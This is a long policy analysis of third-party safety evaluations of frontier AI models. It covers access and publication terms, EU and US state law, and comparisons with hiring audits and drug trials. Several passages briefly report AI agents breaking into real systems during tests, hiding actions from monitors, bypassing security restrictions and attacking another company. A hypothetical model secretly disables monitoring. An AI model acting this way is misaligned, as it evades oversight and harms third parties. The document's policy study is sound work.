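Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI released in September 2026 would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. OpenAI also wanted assessors to recommend practical fixes, and it accepted that their conclusions could directly affect a model's safety case, the structured argument that the company is managing the risks adequately.

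Giving a company time to fix a fault before publication is sensible, since a report on a working attack could help criminals use it. Security researchers often set a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then publish whether or not the fault is fixed. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry and keeps it from delaying publication indefinitely. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure periods and a process for resolving disputes.

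According to Mowshowitz, an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, but Apollo can find no log to prove it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may not publish what the engineer said, but it may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

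The terms for the other assessors vary. Transluce, a research lab that will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety, and will publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's findings may well lead to more fixes than the other assessors' findings, but the public will have trouble telling whether they do.

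Evaluators have drafted their own standard, AEF-1, through an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. If most evaluators insisted on these conditions, a developer that disliked one evaluator's terms would find it harder to hire another that accepted weaker ones.

A January 2026 proposal would grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The levels would measure how far readers can rely on an audit rather than how safe the system is, since an auditor could find a serious fault at any level.

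Higher levels would also help with follow-up, because an auditor who monitors the company continuously can see whether a fix worked and lasted, which an auditor who leaves after six weeks may never learn. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, did audit work with Google DeepMind in 2026.

### Whether weak terms are better than no access

The main objection to stricter terms is that developers would stop inviting evaluators. They can withdraw access quickly. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. It had a good reason, since its models had broken into real systems during such tests. It resumed the tests after building a tool to block escape attempts. But the evaluators had no right to continue, and a company could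 as easily suspend tests because it disliked the results.

Evaluations can also make systems safer when the evaluators have limited rights to publish. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, they could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. According to CNA, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If they had insisted on publishing everything, OpenAI might have refused the test and left the flaws in place.

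Critics reply that such access creates false assurance. Mother Jones objected to OpenAI calling its November assessments independent when the company had the final say on much of what the assessors could investigate and could set different terms for each. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired similarly argued that the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing assessors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them much more. The three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how OpenAI dealt with outsiders, though they may hold a grudge.

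The harm from false assurance depends on what readers believe about the evaluation. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious safety problem, and evaluators never report a problem that isn't there. Evaluators with full access find 16 of the 20, so 4 of the 84 companies with a clean report have a problem, or about 5%. Evaluators with poor access find only 4, so 16 of the 96 companies with a clean report have a problem, or about 17%.

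A clean report from the weaker evaluation is still slightly reassuring, because without any evaluation the risk would be 20%. But readers may mistake it for a clean report from the stronger evaluation and think the risk is 5%. A regulator that made this mistake might cancel an inspection it would otherwise have carried out, so weak access could leave the public worse off than no access, even if every sentence in the report is true.

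Developers and evaluators could avoid much of this harm by publishing the terms of access, the questions they excluded and whether anything was redacted. This would reveal few trade secrets. Developers could also answer each recommendation in writing without publishing sensitive details, since they could decline a recommendation and give only a general reason. They have a stronger case against unrestricted publication of evidence, and evaluators may sometimes have to accept limits on publication to get access.

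Judging by recent agreements, evaluators can demand more than they once could. Anthropic gave METR's embedded team deeper access and gave up its veto over the team's reports, and OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain how redactions affected Apollo's conclusions. But both companies were under heavy public pressure, and METR is unusually well known. A small evaluator that asked for the same terms might lose the work, and Anthropic still reserves its best terms for METR.

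Pooled funding could strengthen smaller evaluators. Developers would pay into a common fund instead of paying evaluators directly, and an independent board would assign the work. An evaluator that criticised one developer could then still get its next assignment from the board. The board could also refuse to fund any evaluation in which the developer held a veto, so that evaluators would not have to negotiate over vetoes on their own.

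The contributors would need to commit their money for several years, because a company that could withdraw it after a bad report would keep much of its influence. A fund also could not force a developer to give access. Even METR, which takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, depends on their goodwill for access.

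## Legal duties to disclose, report or act on a finding

Company policies and voluntary agreements leave developers free to reject an evaluator's advice. Laws in the EU and several US states limit that freedom, though mostly indirectly. The EU can make a developer reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But neither requires a developer to fix a fault simply because an outside evaluator has reported it.

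### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based, and calls such a company a "provider". The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

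Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

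Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, but the duty to mitigate a risk applies however the provider learned of it. If a commissioned evaluator finds that a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the provider cannot lawfully ignore the risk just because the test was voluntary. It can still argue that the evaluator was wrong or that existing safeguards are good enough.

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission check such an argument by requesting documents and information from the provider, which could include an evaluator's confidential report. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. The power to evaluate models has applied since 2 August 2026,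 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand every level of access that a provider's own employees have when it evaluates a model, including access to the weights and source code (Article 2). The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record its tests. Commissioned third-party evaluators have to negotiate for this protection from logging and do not always get it.

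The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. Under Article 3 of the regulation, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the appointment of METR or Apollo Research, which have the experience the Commission needs but have worked with several leading developers. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the provider may object to an appointment, and the Commission may end it if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence.

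If the Commission's own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act lets it request that the provider mitigate the risk. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the same fine on a provider that refuses access to a model or supplies misleading information.

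In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Commission must have preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. An alarming test result is therefore not enough by itself, but it might be enough if the provider has failed to address it.

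Providers get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can fine them. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting access to the model, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A provider that ignored an evaluator's warning in January 2027 could therefore still be fined in 2036.

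The public may learn little from an evaluation, because the implementing regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results and Article 9 generally prevents it from disclosing business secrets it obtains in proceedings. The Commission can disclose information despite a company's objection if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must notify the company first.

### The code of practice

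The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how providers can meet their duties under the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the chapter on safety and security must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

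The exception for comparably safe models lets developers avoid repeating expensive tests after a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, at least at first, and two versions of the same model can behave very differently, as the early and final versions of Claude Opus 4 did.

The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator allows for the shortage of good ones. It could also reward a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. If an evaluator declined because the developer offered it three days and no right to publish, the AI Office would have to decide whether the developer had made reasonable efforts.

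Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Access can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission.

The code does not specify how much access is enough for a particular model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap. The lowest, proposed for minor updates, only lets evaluators send the model questions and read its outputs. The middle level also lets them see some of the model's internals and gives them substantial information about it. The highest, proposed for models with a step change in capabilities, gives them full access, including the ability to train the model further.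 According to the paper, Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A provider that has signed the code sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the provider's risk assessment and safeguards and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under Measure 7.4, the provider must include any available reports from outside evaluators or, if it used no outside evaluators, explain which exception it relied on.

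However, the provider only has to include evaluators' reports as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. These obligations mostly protect the provider, which could waive them, so it would be odd for a provider to cite its own contract to withhold a report. If one did, the AI Office could ask for the report under Article 91 of the Act.

The code is not legally binding, even on signatories. Under Article 55 of the Act, signatories may use it to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must do so by other adequate means. The Commission fines providers for breaching the Act, not the code, but it can take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused, but it has the same duties under Article 55.

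### California's SB 53

California relies on public disclosure more than on powers to investigate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where providers report directly to regulators. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

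The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refers to outside evaluators twice. Under section 22757.12(a)(5) of the Business and Professions Code, a large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Under section 22757.12(c)(2), it must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as this report.

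This wording gives the developer some choice about what to reveal. If an evaluator's test is one of the assessments made under the framework, the developer must summarise its result. But if the developer treats the test as separate research, it could argue that it only has to mention that an evaluator was involved, or perhaps that it doesn't have to mention the evaluator at all.

Section 22757.12(e) limits this freedom by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer would probably violate it by writing that outside evaluators had found no serious problems when one of them had. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, so a developer that honestly judged the evaluator to be mistaken would have a defence.

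Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under evaluators' contracts, readers have often received less information about redactions than this. These rules cover only the developer's documents, so the evaluator's own report may still never be published.

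SB 53 does not directly require developers to fix what an evaluator finds, but it does require large developers to follow their own frameworks. Under section 22757.15, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises in its framework not to sell any model above a certain threshold without extra safeguards, that promise becomes enforceable once an evaluator's finding shows that a model is above it.

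A developer can protect itself by making vague promises. It can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise may be harder to enforce if OpenAI makes it only in its *Preparedness Framework*, which is separate from the document that explains how it meets its legal obligations.

An earlier version of the bill would have given the state a better way to check developers' claims by requiring annual third-party audits. The California Assembly explained that the audits would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, records that amendments removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections.

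Anthropic supported the amended bill because it would formalise practices that Anthropic and others already followed, and stop competitors from dropping them. Business groups wanted it weakened further. For example, they objected to having to justify redactions and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. This is the law's most serious weakness for commissioned evaluations. If a developer misdescribes a finding and a contract forbids the evaluator to object, the attorney general may have no reason to investigate.

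### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* differs slightly, though. Section 1421 requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, including its use of third parties.

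New York does not require developers to fix problems either, but they must follow their frameworks there too. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Section 1429 also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting or publication requirements, which could include a fuller account of what evaluators found. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final act left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

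Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most findings from evaluations will not qualify. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

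OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. It would have had to do so only if the agents' deception had substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack apparently caused no deaths.

Illinois has gone further than either state. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will get the full report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer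 complied with the act, so the audit might not include new tests of the developer's models.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

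| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | How the government could block them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | It could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous |

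The FRONTIER Act, at least as introduced in July, is the most explicit about follow-up. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the government would license independent assessors to examine how companies respond to the risks they detect. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk". Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) adds that developers would have to publish information about their models and report safety incidents.

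The sponsors' June discussion draft had been more specific. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it required an audit every six months by licensed auditors with full access to a developer's records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that left one violation uncorrected for 30 days would owe up to $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

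The MONITOR Act would change developers' incentives the most. At present, a developer can usually release a model without resolving an evaluator's criticism. If it needed approval first, it would have to persuade an official that the criticism was wrong or that it had dealt with the problem. The official would need enough independence to refuse, since refusing would delay an expensive product.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act first published an outline, announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Their draft would give the government the most direct access to evidence, because its own evaluators would work inside the companies. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.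 Developers released several generations of models in the past 18 months, so the first evaluations under the act would cover models quite unlike today's.

### What the government institutes can do

The US government's main testing body, CAISI, currently has no power of its own to compel developers and works with them by agreement. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorised CAISI. The executive order of 2 June also created only a voluntary system for vetting advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

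The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, likewise depends on developers' cooperation. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release.

Both institutes can still give their findings to the developer and recommend changes. They can also inform ministers and other parts of government, as far as their agreements and the law allow. If CAISI found that a model could hack into power stations, for example, it could alert the agencies that protect them, and those agencies could warn the operators without any change to the model.

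Publishing a finding is harder. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. Journalists can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but its fourth exemption protects confidential commercial information. An official who wants to publish a finding about an unreleased model will usually need the developer's agreement, much as a private evaluator does.

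Governments also have informal influence, because they buy AI systems and write the rules that developers will have to follow. A developer may feel obliged to act on a government finding even when no law requires it. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But informal pressure is hard for outsiders to observe, and a developer with good political connections might escape it.

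### When the law overrides a confidentiality agreement

Confidentiality agreements do not protect information from a valid legal demand. A court or a congressional committee can require an evaluator to hand over documents, and OpenAI's researcher terms expressly allow disclosure that the law requires. But if an evaluator cannot reveal that it found something serious, investigators may never know to ask for the documents.

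Whistleblower laws protect people who volunteer information, and SB 53 added such protection to California's Labor Code. Under section 1107.1, a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to show that the developer has broken any law.

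Section 1107 probably does not cover outside evaluators. It defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but does not specify the employer. A METR researcher could argue that they fit this definition. But the legislature deliberately removed contractors from the bill, and other parts of the section, such as the duty to post notices in the developer's workplaces, suggest that the legislature meant the developer's own staff.

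Legal protection is therefore oddly uneven in embedded evaluation. If an Anthropic employee and an embedded METR employee read the same alarming log, the Anthropic employee could report it to the attorney general with clear legal protection, while the METR employee would have to rely on weaker rules.

Laws in California and New York let any member of the public, including evaluators, report a critical safety incident to a state agency. The agencies must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review others. Neither law protects an outsider who breaks a contract by making a report.

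A federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), protects individuals, including contractors and consultants, from trade secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. But a dangerous model is not in itself a violation, and a developer might still sue for breach of contract.

Evaluators are better protected in the EU. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. Article 4 of the directive covers contractors and their staff as well as employees, and Article 21 shields them from liability for breaking confidentiality if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the infringement. Article 19 prohibits retaliation, such as cancelling a contract for services, which an evaluator that depends on a developer for access has particular reason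 to fear. It is less clear how much these rules would help an American evaluator that tested an American company's model in California.

### Misleading investors

Securities law also limits what developers can conceal when they sell shares or other securities. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Section 11 applies once the statement takes effect, so it will matter for filings like Anthropic's S-1. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Rule 10b-5 prohibits misleading statements more broadly, including in sales of shares in private companies.

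Neither rule obliges a company to reveal every unfavourable finding. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements, although a half-truth can. If a developer told investors that independent evaluators had judged its models low-risk, while holding an unpublished review that contradicted this, the investors could sue if the omission was important enough to affect their decisions. They would have a weaker case if the developer had never mentioned evaluators.

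Securities law also contains the clearest American exception to evaluators' confidentiality agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from using such an agreement to stop an individual from telling the commission about a possible securities violation. The rule also covers people who are not employees, so an outside evaluator could tell the SEC that a developer had misled investors about the evaluation's findings, but might have no clear right to warn a safety agency about the danger itself.

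### A dangerous finding before release

A hypothetical case illustrates how these laws fit together. On 11 January 2027, an evaluator tells a large developer that its new model, planned for release in three weeks, gives novices expert-level help with making a biological weapon. This puts the model above the danger threshold in the developer's framework, where the developer promises extra safeguards for any such model. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice, and the model is large enough for all three laws to apply.

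| | What the developer must do | By when | Who learns of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mitigate the risk and describe the evaluation in its Model Report | By the release | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California | Add the promised safeguards; summarise the risk assessment, its results and the evaluators' involvement | By the release | The public, through the transparency report |
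| New York | The same as in California | By the release | The public, through the transparency report |

Nothing is due on 11 January itself. The deadlines for reporting incidents do not apply, because the finding is not an incident: nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. The developer has three weeks in which it can add safeguards, repeat the test or postpone the release, and does not have to tell any authority during that time.

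If a developer with a turnover of €20 billion releases a model on 1 February without the safeguards promised in its framework, it could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but only $1 million for a first violation in New York and $1 million per violation in California. It could avoid the American fines by weakening its framework before the release, as long as it published the change and a justification by 3 March, but it would still have to mitigate the risk in the EU.

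If the developer cancels the release, the public may never learn of the finding, because neither state requires a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. Large developers must still send both states a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, and the developer might leave this finding out because the danger lay in how customers would use the model, and they will now never get it.

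The deadlines are much shorter if the evaluator finds a critical safety incident. Suppose the model secretly disables the developer's monitoring during an ordinary coding test, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That counts as a critical safety incident because the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour. If the developer learns the relevant facts on 11 January, it must tell New York's new office within 72 hours, by 14 January, and California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, by 26 January. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require it to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

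The public would not see these reports either, because both states exempt them from public records laws. California will publish anonymised, combined information about such incidents each year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028.

### Regulators' use of evaluators' findings

It is unclear whether any regulator has ordered a fix or imposed a fine because of a commissioned evaluation. Regulators often keep investigations confidential, so one could be under way without the public knowing. There has also been little time for enforcement, since the Commission gained its powers to evaluate models and fine providers only in August 2026 and New York's law is not yet in force. When OpenAI changed its gpt-oss tests and Anthropic retrained Claude Opus 4 in 2025, no law required either company to follow the evaluators' advice.

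Lawmakers have reacted faster to incidents than to evaluators' reports. WLRN links several of the federal proposals to the attack on Hugging Face. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack and more than a month before METR and Redwood Research published their investigation.

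## What mandatory audits and clinical trials show about publication and follow-up

AI safety laws are too new to show whether compulsory audits work better than voluntary ones. Rules on hiring software, drug trials and privacy have a longer record. In each case, the company under examination hires the people who examine it, as AI developers do:

| | Who controls the report | Does a regulator hold an unedited copy? |
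|---|---|---|
| Hiring software in New York City | The employer, which must post it | No |
| Drug trials in the United States | Often the drug company | Yes, if the company seeks approval for the drug |
| Facebook's privacy programme | Facebook and the regulator both received it | Yes |
| Commissioned AI evaluations | Depends on the contract | Sometimes |

### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. Since July 2023, they have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for racial and gender bias. They must also post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.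 Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the law allows an employer to post a bad result and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023 they checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

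The researchers did not conclude that most employers were breaking the law, because outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the tool's score. The law applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two companies rank applicants with the same software, but one gives the ranking 60% of the weight in its decisions and the other gives it 30% and an interview 70%, only the first needs an audit.

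Each employer also judges for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell how many of the employers without a posted audit should have posted one.

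The study has other limits. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

The audits that employers posted were suspiciously favourable, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so for an innocent reason, such as no longer using the tool.

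Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. Publishing it could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue them. The city's fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A newsletter from the comptroller's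 office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing.

Even the comptroller's review identified only potential violations, so it does not establish how many of the 32 companies broke the law. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

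AI evaluations have the same problem of discretion. If a developer's transparency report in California mentions no outside test, readers cannot tell whether there was none or the developer thought it did not count. The EU's code of practice handles this better because a developer that used no outside evaluator must give the AI Office a reason, which the office can check.

Regulators of the largest AI models mostly do not share New York's difficulty in identifying who is covered. Thousands of employers might use hiring software without anyone outside noticing, but only a few companies train the largest AI models, and the laws identify them mainly by computing power and revenue. Regulators therefore know which companies to ask about evaluations, even if they do not know how many each has commissioned.

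A mandate also does not guarantee that audits are comparable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. AI evaluators have even more to decide because they have no single agreed measure like the impact ratio.

### Who may publish a drug trial

Drug companies often contract university doctors to test their products, and the contracts commonly restrict what the doctors may publish. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the plans of 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 plans that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) let the company block a paper or at least review it first.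 The wording was often too ambiguous to separate these two rights, so it is unclear how many companies held a veto. The paper also summarises an earlier Danish study, which found that companies could have prevented publication in half of its trials.

The restrictions persisted a decade later. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, studied 42 trials that Danish committees approved in 2012 and 2013. Contracts restricted publication in 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten they partly sponsored. In 13 of the 42 trials, the doctors had to comply with the company's comments on their papers. None of the consent forms in the restricted trials mentioned the restrictions. Paludan-Müller's team had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, which prevented them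 from sharing their detailed data.

Readers of medical journals rarely learned about these terms. Kasenda's team could compare the trial plan with a published article in 268 cases, and 197 of the articles did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested the authors had been free to publish, but the plans for 18 of those trials contained restrictions. METR's notes on independence compare well with these articles.

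### The antidepressant trials

A right to block publication does not prove that anyone used it. To find out whether results are missing, researchers need a complete list of trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for the drugs it reviews. A company seeking approval must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the trial plans before the trials start, so a company cannot easily hide a failed trial or change what the trial was meant to measure.

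*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what appeared in journals:

| FDA's view of the trial | Total | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

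The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), but journal articles presented 48 of the 51 published trials as positive (94%). Unpublished trials account for only about half of this gap. The FDA considered 37 of the published trials positive (73%), and the articles raised the figure to 94% by presenting 11 others as positive too.

Catching the 11 misreported trials required the FDA's own analysis as well as a list of trials, so a public register of AI evaluations would not be enough by itself to catch misreporting.

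The distortion also made the drugs look about a third more effective. Their average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

The study could not determine whether negative results went unpublished because companies and researchers did not submit them or because journals rejected them. The studies of contracts do not settle this, because they looked at different trials. The size of the distortion also varies. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made the same kind of comparison for 24 trials. Four were unpublished, none of them favourable to the drug, but the link between a trial's result and its publication was not statistically significant.

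### What compulsory reporting changed

In 2007 Congress required companies and researchers to register most drug and medical device trials beyond the earliest phase, and to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Under the current rules, they must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and generally report results within a year of collecting the main data. If they do not, they risk fines of more than $10,000 a day.

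Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, compared trials from before and after the law. Their sample was 142 industry-funded trials of 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions, which the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014:

| | Before the law (101 trials) | After the law (41 trials) |
|---|---|---|
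| Registered | 64% | 100% |
| Results on ClinicalTrials.gov | 10% | 100% |
| Published in a journal | 90% | 100% |
| How much likelier positive trials were to be published without a misleading interpretation | 2.47 times | 1.20 times |

The last figure, 1.20, is statistically indistinguishable from no difference.

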